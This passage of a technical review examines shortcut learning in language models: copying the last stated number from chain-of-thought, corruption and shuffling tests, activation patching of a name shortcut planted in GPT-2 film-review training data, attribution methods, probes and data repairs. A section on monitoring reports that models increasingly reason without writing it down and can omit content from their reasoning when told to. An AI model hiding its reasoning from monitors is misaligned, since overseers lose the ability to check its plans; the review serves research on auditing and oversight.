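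The model also has to answer immediately, because otherwise it can solve the problem again. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, removed all the reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 still got 46% right when it could write freely before answering. When the prompt ended with "Thus, the answer is", it got none right.

An early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), found that models depended on their written reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. This dependence was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy, so an accuracy gain from chain of thought is weak evidence that the model's answer follows from the particular steps it wrote.

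### Liu's ladder of conditions

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what small models do at readout. Liu tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) on the first 500 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With ordinary reasoning, Qwen solved 67% of them, Llama 46% and Gemma 66%. For each model, Liu then kept only the problems it had solved, and edited the reasoning before the answer marker.

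The table shows accuracy in each condition, illustrated with the egg problem. The last two rows come from slightly larger problem sets than the others.

| Condition | Reasoning before the answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | (none) | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Every number wrong | 2 × 15 = 46. 46 − 10 = 20. The answer is 20. | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong last number | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 20. The answer is 20. | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
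| Correct steps, last number removed | 3 × 12 = 36. | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, with a closing sentence | 3 × 12 = 36. The answer is determined by the steps above. | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong steps, correct last number | 2 × 15 = 46. 46 − 10 = 28. The answer is 28. | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Everything correct | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. The answer is 28. | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

When the steps were correct but the last number was wrong, Qwen's accuracy was 7.6%, almost the same as when every number was wrong. When the steps were wrong but the last number was correct, its accuracy was 100%. Correct steps therefore made no measurable difference as long as the text supplied a final number. When that number was wrong, Qwen gave it as the answer 92% of the time.

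Qwen could sometimes use the steps to finish the calculation, but having a final number to copy stopped it from doing so. When Liu removed that number and left the earlier steps in place, Qwen's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%. It scored only 10.6% with no reasoning, so it was not just solving the problem from the question.

Qwen usually had a short calculation left to finish. In 237 of the 308 shortened solutions, one arithmetic operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gave the answer, and Qwen got 45% of these right. It got 23% of the other 71 right, so it could occasionally do more than one step.

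The 100% scores are hard to interpret because Liu had selected problems that Qwen could solve, which left no room for correct steps to raise its score. Liu therefore repeated the comparison with the base version of Qwen, which had not been instruction-tuned. It scored 73.5% when the steps were wrong but the last number was correct, and only 2 points more when everything was correct, a difference that could be chance.

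### Position and wording

In a second experiment, Liu left the correct solution and its answer in the text but added a sentence with a wrong number, such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." This makes a conflict set for the rule "copy the last number". When the wrong number was one away from the correct answer, Qwen and Llama both copied it 95% of the time. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, Qwen copied it 88% of the time and Llama 87%.

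As a control, Liu added filler that contained no number. This reduced Llama's accuracy by less than half a point, but Qwen's by 22 points. Qwen was therefore somewhat sensitive to added text, but that does not explain why it gave the inserted number as its answer.

Position turned out to be only part of the rule. Liu put the same wrong number in the same final position and varied the words around it:

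| Words around the wrong number | Qwen copied it | Llama copied it |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

More accurately, the shortcut is to give the last number that the text presents as the answer, not just any number that comes last. This is less strange, since a person asked to report the result of someone else's solution might also copy its final line. It is still a problem for an auditor because the model usually copies that line even when it contradicts the steps above it.

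The shortcut also works well on ordinary text. When Qwen wrote its own reasoning, it was right 99.7% of the time if the correct answer was the last number and 3.0% if it was not. The base version of Qwen already copied wrong numbers 72% of the time, so instruction tuning did not create this behavior. Worked solutions in the training text usually end with their answers, so they are an obvious possible source of the copying, but Liu's experiments do not trace it to particular data.

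### Gemma and larger models

Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Even with an unaltered solution, it gave the correct answer only 60% of the time, apparently because Liu's way of inserting the text did not work well with it. On the 196 problems where it responded normally, it copied the added wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time. In the ladder, however, it gave the wrong last number 57% of the time. The samples differ, but so does the text, because the ladder removed every copy of the correct answer. Perhaps Gemma tends to give a correct number when the text contains one and otherwise often copies a wrong number from the text.

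Liu found much less copying of wrong numbers in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B copied them 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 32%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Both models still depended heavily on finding the correct answer in the text. Correct steps also helped at this size, adding 5 points to Qwen's accuracy and 20 to Llama's. Liu calls these results preliminary because they cover only two models.

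*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports a very different result for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Garcia replaced the last sentence of correct GSM8K solutions with a wrong answer, and the model followed it in 59% of cases. With a more forceful wrong ending, it did so in all 200. Differences in how the experiments presented the solution and the wrong answer probably explain much of the disagreement. A model's copying rate is therefore not very informative without the exact wording.

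The effect faded in the largest model Garcia tested, Qwen2.5-32B, which followed the wrong answer 1% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen3-14B and 30% for Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters). Training a model to reason at length did not produce a similar drop. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed the wrong answer 98% of the time.

### Corruption tests can find the answer instead of the computation

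Garcia mainly challenged a common method for deciding which reasoning steps matter. Researchers corrupt the beginning, middle or end of the reasoning and conclude that the important computation happens in the part whose corruption lowers accuracy most. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, corrupting the last third of the solution reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds had no effect.

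But GSM8K solutions end by stating the answer, and the original test had mostly located the sentence containing it. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%. On artificial problems whose last steps did not state the answer, the beginning mattered most, and corrupting it reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

Garcia recommends three checks before anyone interprets such a test:

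1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well, it may not be using the reasoning at all.
2. Record where the reasoning states its final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, instead of testing one position.

If the solutions end by stating the answer, the auditor should also repeat the test with that sentence replaced by a neutral one. The auditor should try out the replacement first, because one of Garcia's placeholders, a promise to verify the computation, led Qwen2.5-7B to put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers.

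### What tolerance to shuffling implies

A model that follows an argument should presumably do worse when the steps are out of order. When Liu shuffled the steps, accuracy fell, but Qwen kept 68% of the improvement that ordered reasoning gave over no reasoning, and Llama kept 83%.

Most of the accuracy lost to shuffling came from moving the step that contained the answer. When Liu kept that step at the end and shuffled the others, accuracy was within a point of what it was with all the steps in order. On longer solutions, Qwen scored 61% with the answer step at the front, 69% with it three quarters of the way through, and 99% with it at the end. The sharp rise at the end fits copying better than a gradual preference for recent text.

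Tolerance to shuffling is clearly not universal. On logic puzzles with letters as answers, shuffling reduced Qwen's accuracy from 90% to 40% (guessing would score 33%) and Llama's from 43% to 9%. These puzzles differ from arithmetic in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the different result.

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on much larger models: OLMo-3.1 (32 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (120 billion) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion). Each model received its own reasoning in altered form and had to answer at once. The AIME results were:

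| Reasoning supplied | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| All words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| None | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point on Chen and colleagues' mathematics problems, but on their programming problems OLMo fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-OSS from 50% to 43%. Their summary of the effect gives only the smaller loss. A model can copy a number from anywhere in the shuffled text, but it has to put the lines of a program back in the right order.

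The answer is easy to find in these traces because it tends to recur. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the correct answer, 70, appears seven times, and shuffling the lines leaves all seven intact. When they hid every occurrence of the answer, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, or to 71% if the lines were also shuffled. The model could therefore often recover the answer from the other numbers, though this may take very little work, since the example would still show "21+49" with the answer hidden.

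The larger models do not seem to use the crude rule Liu found in the small ones. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and GPT-OSS stayed at 91%. It fell only to 86% when the lines were shuffled, so it was not choosing the most frequent answer. Chen's test differs from Liu's, which always placed the wrong number last, but the result agrees with Garcia's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model almost never followed a wrong final line.

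So tolerance to shuffling shows that a model can get the answer from the finished text without following the steps in order. It doesn't show that the model copied the answer, since a capable model could also put the steps back together, or that the order was unimportant when the model wrote them. In the egg problem, "36 − 8" makes sense only after the model has worked out 36, even if a later reader needs only the 28. Chen and colleagues suggest that models might one day generate reasoning steps in parallel, but acknowledge that they tested only answer extraction.

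### Whether the model computed while writing

Liu's ladder has the same limit. It gives a model finished reasoning and measures what the model does with it, and Liu makes no claim about what the model computed while writing.

Liu reports one check on unedited output. When the three models wrote freely, their answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96% to 97% of the time, and 91% to 96% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu argues that if the models had computed their answers, their wrong answers would have been spread over other numbers. This is not convincing, because a model that works through every step and slips on one will also finish with a wrong number and report it. The match is what we would expect from copying, but it is weak evidence about where the last number came from.

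A better test is to interrupt the model as it writes. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B reason through 200 problems, stopped it after each step and made it answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after it, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% with the complete reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The models evidently did not have the answers at the start, and writing the steps helped them reach them.

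Written reasoning can produce the answer even when the model copies its final answer from the last line of that reasoning. For example, a model can write "3 × 12 = 36", use the 36 to get 28, and then copy the 28 into its answer. The copying only becomes a problem when something has changed the last line.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to larger reasoning models, cutting the reasoning after every sentence. It used only cases where the reasoning had clearly helped. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the answer hardly changed after that. Gemma-4-26B typically reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The remaining text often included doubts and rechecks that had almost no effect on the answer.

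Scalena and colleagues also altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of cases when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model still had all the undamaged reasoning from before the jump when the changes came later, but only damaged text when they came earlier. Garcia's work also suggests checking whether the jump only marks the first sentence that states the answer. Even so, a passage in which a model appears to verify its work is poor evidence that the verification could have changed the answer.

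### What this means for monitoring

One reason developers read a model's reasoning is to judge whether its answer is sound by checking the steps. Some training methods automate this with *process reward models*, which score each step instead of only the result. Liu's results are a reason for caution with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, because a high score for the steps may have little to do with how the model produced its answer.

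For such models, Liu recommends verifying the answer and checking how often it matches the last number in the reasoning, which is a simple sign of copying. It also helps to compare the final line with the steps, since correct steps followed by a wrong last number produced worse answers than the same steps cut short. A model's confidence is not a good substitute for these checks. In *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), using confidence to choose among several answers worked about as well after researchers shuffled or truncated the reasoning, so the confidence scores barely depended on whether the argument was coherent.

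The other purpose is to catch a model that is planning something harmful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading the reasoning is a valuable but imperfect way to do this, and that changes in how developers build models could make it stop working. Copying at readout matters less here. If a model has to write out a plan to carry it out, a monitor can find the plan in the text regardless of how the model produces its last line. The monitor could miss the plan if the model can plan without writing it down, or can keep the revealing parts out of its written reasoning.

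Both abilities appear to be growing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models solve harder problems without written reasoning and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. Models still struggle to sustain such omissions when the reasoning is very long, and the tests do not show how often models leave things out without being asked.

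An auditor who wants to rely on a model's written reasoning should test the model on the same kind of task with that reasoning switched off. If the model fails, it probably needs the written steps, although they may still omit something important. If it succeeds, a harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the model's actual reasoning was harmless. The auditor should repeat the test for each new model, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

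## Locating the shortcut in the model's internal computation

Editing a model's inputs or its written reasoning shows what the answer depends on, but not how the network produces it. Two models can follow the same shortcut equally often for different reasons. In the two-number task, one model might never compare the numbers. Another might compare them but also have an attention head that copies the second number to the output and overrides the comparison. Both would answer 17 to "42, 17". Switching off the copying head would fix the second model, but the first would still have no way to find the correct answer.

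Internal analysis can locate the components that turn an artifact into an answer and show whether they use the rest of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of the field, arranges the methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, probes and attribution methods suggest where the relevant information is, and interventions on components test how the model produces the behaviour. Interventions require the most resources and access to the weights, so it makes sense to confirm a shortcut with a conflict set before looking for it inside the network.

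### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs a counterfactual pair and three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, give the model the input that contains the cue, and record how strongly it favours each answer.
2. In the altered run, give it the other member of the pair, in which the cue is missing or reversed, and save the activations.
3. In the patched run, give it the first input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. Everything later in the network then recomputes from the replacement.

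The effect of component S on input x is the difference between the clean and patched runs:

s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x[S ← h̃_S]))

Here f is the model, h̃_S is the component's activation from the altered run, and M is a number that summarises the output, usually a *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

Suppose M is the logit of "42" minus the logit of "17", and a model always picks the second number, so that M is 4 on "17, 42" and −4 on "42, 17". A researcher patches one head's output from the second run into the first, and M falls from 4 to −2. The head's effect is 6, which is three quarters of the total difference of 8 between the two runs. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component and ranks the components by effect.

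The logit difference is more useful than the final answer because it also captures changes too small to switch the answer. The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the other. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, cites earlier work showing that results can vary substantially with the metric and the method. A large effect is therefore evidence that a component contributes under one setup, but it does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

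### Path patching and logit attribution

A component can change the output directly or by changing what later components do. *Path patching* separates these effects by replacing an activation along a single connection, for example from one head to the output, while the rest of the network still receives the original value. The same formula applies to a connection instead of a component. A researcher usually starts at the output, finds the components with the largest direct effects, and then patches the connections that lead into them. The components and connections found this way form a *circuit*.

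Models have so many connections that testing each one is slow. Barez and colleagues describe a faster approximation, edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. The approximation can miss effects that depend on interactions between components.

*Logit attribution* needs only one run and no intervention. At each position, a transformer's final activation is essentially the sum of the outputs its components have added there. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying that activation by a vector for the token. A researcher can multiply the output z of a single component by the same vectors:

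LD(z) = z · (W[A] − W[B])

W[A] and W[B] are the vectors for two possible answers, A and B. A positive result means the component directly favours A over B. This is a quick way to find candidates, but it doesn't test what would happen without the component.

### A shortcut planted in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used these methods to trace a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts from IMDB film reviews as negative or positive. In a small share of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one of two chosen names, a "positive name" in positive reviews and a "negative name" in negative ones.

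The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each tested with its original name, the positive name and the negative name. The versions in which the name contradicts the review form a conflict set. When 0.3% of the training reviews (72 of 24,862) contained cues, the model averaged 77% accuracy on reviews with their original names. The negative name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the positive name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%, an average loss of 33 percentage points.

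Even cues in just 0.1% of the reviews (about 24) caused a loss of 11 points. With cues in 1%, the loss was 72 points, and the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews that contained the positive name. The loss was still about 19 points when only 90% of a name's training reviews had the matching label.

A dataset check could have caught even the rarer cue. A name that appears in 24 reviews, all with the same label, has a z-score of 4.9 on the test for single features, just above the threshold of 4.6 after correcting for 10,000 words.

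To find the circuit, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the planted negative name. For the altered runs, they replaced that name with a random one of the same gender and token length. Most of the direct effect on the label came from a few attention heads in the last layers, which they named the Label Heads. The main one was head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting from zero in a 12-layer model). It attended more to the planted name than to random names, and logit attribution showed that its output also changed the balance between the labels more for the planted name.

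The researchers then patched the connections that supply the Label Heads with information. The important components were the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position separately, especially the first-layer MLP. In their account, the early MLPs add learned associations to the name, and the late heads copy the result to the final position, where it changes the label. The patching is good evidence for this route, but the idea that the MLPs retrieve facts or associations about the actor also relies on earlier research into what such layers do.

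They next tested how much of the shortcut this circuit explained. They gave the model reviews with random names, but patched in the activations the circuit would have had with the negative name. On positive reviews, the real negative name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and patching the circuit lowered it by 11.0, or 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, patching reproduced 11.4 of the 16.6 points, or 69%. The rest must have come through parts of the network outside the circuit.

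### Whether the model decides too early

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed the complete review. This is partly right. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so if the review continues "but I dozed off", those words don't change the label information stored at the actor's name.

However, the Label Heads act at the final position, in the last layers, after earlier layers could access the whole review. More precisely, the model computes the name's contribution without the later words and then combines it with other evidence. The accuracy figures fit this description. With cues in 0.3% of the training data, the model got 54% of positive reviews right when they contained the negative name, so the other words still affected its answers. With cues in 1%, the name almost always determined the answer.

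To check whether a shortcut bypasses the relevant input altogether, an auditor can patch the relevant words as well as the cue. In the film reviews, the auditor would replace the activations at "dozed off" with those from a favourable phrase of the same length. If the label scores hardly change, the model makes little use of that evidence. Lin and colleagues similarly used patching to follow intermediate results through arithmetic problems.

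### Switching off the heads

Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zero can be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives, so the average is often less disruptive. When Eshuijs and colleagues ablated the Label Heads in one of their trained models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Review | Name in the review | Before ablation | After ablation |
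|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive name | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Positive | Original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Negative name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Positive name | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Negative name | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The average accuracy loss from a conflicting name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the positive name, perhaps because the main patching experiment used only the negative name.

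This model's accuracy on positive reviews with the negative name returned almost to normal, so it had clearly learned to judge the rest of the review too. Other models may not learn this, so if ablation raises accuracy on a two-choice conflict set from near zero to only about 50%, it may have removed the shortcut and left the model guessing.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later heads may compensate when a researcher switches off an earlier one. This is known as the *hydra effect*. An apparent repair also needs retesting on the conflict set after any further training, since the model could start using the shortcut through another route.

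The list of heads does not transfer reliably between models either. Eshuijs and colleagues trained four models with different pairs of names, placing cues in 0.3% of the reviews. Head 11.2 was among the three most important heads in three of the models, but the other top heads varied. When the cues were rarer, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. The researchers suggest that specific components handle a cue only when the cue is common. But the rarest cues reduced accuracy by only one or two points, so there may have been too little shortcut behaviour for patching to locate.

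### Tracing an answer back to words

Patching requires the researcher to already suspect a cue, because they have to write the altered input. *Feature attribution* methods don't have this requirement, because they score every word in the input by its importance to the answer. The researcher can then check the highest-scoring words for any that should not matter.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into such a method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first uses logit attribution to select the set H of heads whose output at the final position T most strongly favours one label. The score of the token at position i is then

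HTA(i) = Σ A_T,i · LD(x_i W_VO), summed over the heads in H

For each head, x_i is the activation at position i in the preceding layer, and W_VO is the matrix that determines what the head would copy from it. The LD term converts that content into a preference between the labels. A_T,i is the head's attention from the final position to position i. A token therefore scores highly if it carries information about the label and the selected heads attend to it.

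The researchers compared HTA with two established methods. LIME hides random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. They tested whether each method scored planted names higher than random names in 1,000 positive reviews.

HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC, the probability that a planted name outscores a random one, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA did better than LIME on Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of planted and random names divided by the scores' typical spread. A larger gap matters because an auditor has to choose a cut-off without knowing which names are planted. HTA also needs only one forward pass, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand.

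HTA had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed the same kind of cue. But in one review it also highlighted an artifact they hadn't planted, the rating "4/10", which LIME and Integrated Gradients almost ignored. The researchers warn that HTA could mislead when a model processes the text properly. The model might gather its result at the final full stop, and HTA would then make the punctuation look important.

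### Attribution methods can miss a known shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why attribution methods need testing on a known shortcut. It opens with one BERT prediction about a film review, in which the word "eastwood" received the highest, a middling or the lowest score depending on the method. A developer who suspected a shortcut based on actors' names could not have used these scores to check for it.

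They tested the methods by planting shortcuts in three text classification datasets. In the simplest version, one artificial word determined the label. In the other two, the label depended on a word appearing together with a second word, or on the order of two words. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on this data scored close to 100% on a test set where only the planted words predicted the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted words therefore had to be the most important ones in those test items.

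The table shows how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. The ranges cover nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older architecture than the transformer.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, measured by its length (L2 norm) | 87–100% | 37–100% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 29–59% | 35–100% |
| Integrated Gradients, with a masked or unknown-word baseline | 47–99% | 71–100% |
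| LIME, with 3,000 altered inputs | 59–100% | 66–100% |

No method was reliable in every case. With the LSTM, the gradient multiplied by the input found all the single-word shortcuts, but only 35% of the planted words for one of the two-word shortcuts. Small implementation choices also mattered. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the success rate to below 50% on every dataset.

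These models are now too old for the ranking of methods to be a reliable guide, but the procedure is still useful. Before relying on an attribution method, an auditor can train a copy of the model with a planted shortcut of the suspected kind and check whether the method finds it.

### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the activations at one layer, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe on the two-number model might identify which position holds the larger number, even though the model always answers with the second number.

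Barez and colleagues describe two safeguards. A *control task* repeats the training with random labels. The accuracy on the real property minus the accuracy on the random labels is the probe's *selectivity*, and a low value suggests that a flexible classifier is finding patterns of its own. *Amnesic probing* tests whether the model uses the information by removing it from the activation h:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

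Here w is the direction the probe uses to separate the two classes. If the model's behaviour changes when it continues from h̃, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the model may have used another copy of the information. Imperfect removal can also damage unrelated information.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tries to get more from probes by training two at each layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. The proposed measure, CDRE, is the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions:

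CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

The value is near zero when the model represents the task and the shortcut along separate directions, and high when those directions overlap. Singh expects overlap to make the shortcut more harmful.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one sentiment task, negative training reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training data had this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. CDRE was high in the later layers. In another version, "Speaker 1:" marked positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" marked negative ones. Probes identified this prefix almost perfectly, but CDRE was lower and Gemma lost much less accuracy. Singh concludes that the overlap between directions predicts harm better than the mere presence of shortcut information.

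The evidence for this is weak. Llama scored 30 points lower without the speaker prefix than with it, twice the corresponding gap for a word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference. Yet its CDRE in the later layers was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 in both cases. Singh also reports that penalising overlap during training improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The plots for additional random seeds are labelled "illustrative", so they may not show real training runs. CDRE may be worth testing further, but an auditor should not yet use it to decide that a shortcut is harmless.

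### Cues that nobody planted

Planted shortcuts are easier to study than natural ones because the researcher knows the cue, controls its frequency and can construct a matching altered input. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) comes closer to an ordinary audit by studying existing chat models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The hint could be a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option or an earlier example with the wrong label.

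They collected questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. At the last position, they replaced each head's output with its output on the same question without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected. They then replaced the outputs of the top eight heads together on test questions, although for Llama a fifth of these questions had also been used to choose the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this corrected 69% to 92% of the changed answers across the four kinds of hint. Replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%.

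Part of the circuit existed before the models were trained as assistants. Most of the base models already followed hints in plain text, and copying the base models' query and output weights for these heads into the assistants barely changed how often the assistants followed hints. Training on human preferences therefore cannot be the only source of the behaviour, although it is unclear from these experiments which pretraining data produced it.

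Gupta and colleagues also show that a random control is informative only if it doesn't overlap with the mechanism being tested. They swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between two training stages of the same model, which accounted for 61% to 73% of the difference in how strongly hints affected the answers. In one model, some random sets of six layers accounted for as much, but those sets included the layer with the circuit's main output head. New random sets that avoided the circuit each accounted for less than 30%.

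Even this study began with hints that researchers already knew about. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, and the circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

### How much a circuit explains

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the film-review circuit, at 57% and 69%, is fairly ordinary. Explaining more usually requires many more components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that it took 61 attention heads to account for 90% of an ordinary GPT-2's behaviour on a simple copying task, but only 9 in a version trained to use sparser attention. The length of a list of heads may therefore depend as much on the researcher's cut-off as on the model.

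Barez and colleagues recommend four tests for any proposed circuit:

- *Necessity:* replace the circuit's activations and measure how much of the behaviour disappears, compared with replacing the same number of random components.
- *Sufficiency:* replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, compared with keeping only a random set of the same size.
- *Interchange:* swap the circuit's activations between inputs that produce different behaviours and check whether the output follows the swap.
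- *Specificity:* measure how much intervening on the circuit changes other behaviours.

The film-review experiments included most of these tests. Ablation tested necessity, and accuracy on reviews with their original names tested specificity. Patching the circuit's activations into reviews with random names was an interchange test, and also a partial test of sufficiency, since the rest of the network kept working normally.

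A component can pass several tests without doing what the researcher thinks it does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five attention heads damaged the model's clock-time arithmetic far more than its other abilities, and restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. These results do not establish that the head selects the operation, such as addition or subtraction, though that would be a natural conclusion.

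Quirke tested this by moving the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. As a control, an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, so other heads may still carry such instructions.

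Explanations can also remain incomplete after careful work on small networks. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, for which researchers proposed one algorithm, then an alternative, and later a broader account covering both. For large models, compute is also a problem. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, and training an interpretable substitute for parts of a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours.

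Newer tools use a model to describe activations in ordinary language, and this model can also take a shortcut. It can reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and guess an explanation from the prompt, without analysing what the network computed. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is severe and common. They also cite a finding that current tools of this kind give automated auditors no clear advantage over behavioural tests.

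Showing that a model has no shortcut is therefore much harder than locating one already visible in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much of the model they examined. For example, an auditor can report finding no shortcut among the 10% of connections with the highest attribution scores, but should not claim on that basis that the model has none.

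## Changing the data so that the shortcut no longer works

Switching off the attention heads that carry a shortcut repairs one trained model, but the next model trained on the same data will probably learn the shortcut again. Changing the data can prevent that. It doesn't require finding the shortcut inside a network, but it usually requires knowing which feature is the artifact.

The table applies five common repairs to the two-number data, in which the larger number comes second in 900 of 1,000 items.

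| Repair | What it does to the two-number data | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keeps the 100 exceptions and 100 of the other items | Data are plentiful |
| Rebalance | Adds 800 new items with the larger number first | New exceptions are cheap to write or collect |
| Randomise the feature | Puts the two numbers of every item in random order | A program can change the feature without changing the task |
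| Add counterfactual examples | Adds a reversed copy of every item | Changing the feature or the answer takes careful editing |
| Reweight | Counts each exception nine times as much as an ordinary item | Nobody can edit the items, but some exceptions exist |

After any of these changes, the shortcut "say the second number" does no better than guessing on the training data. Randomising is the best choice here because it takes almost no effort and keeps every item. Filtering discards 80% of the data and can create new artifacts.

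Reweighting keeps all the items but reduces the effective sample size. With 900 ordinary items and 100 exceptions, weights of 0.56 and 5 make the two groups count equally. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted items are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were exceptions, the effective size would be about 40, and a large network could memorise those 10. Reweighting can't help if there are no exceptions.

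Equal shares may not be enough either, as Shinoda and colleagues found with the position rule in question answering.

### Comparing models trained before and after the repair

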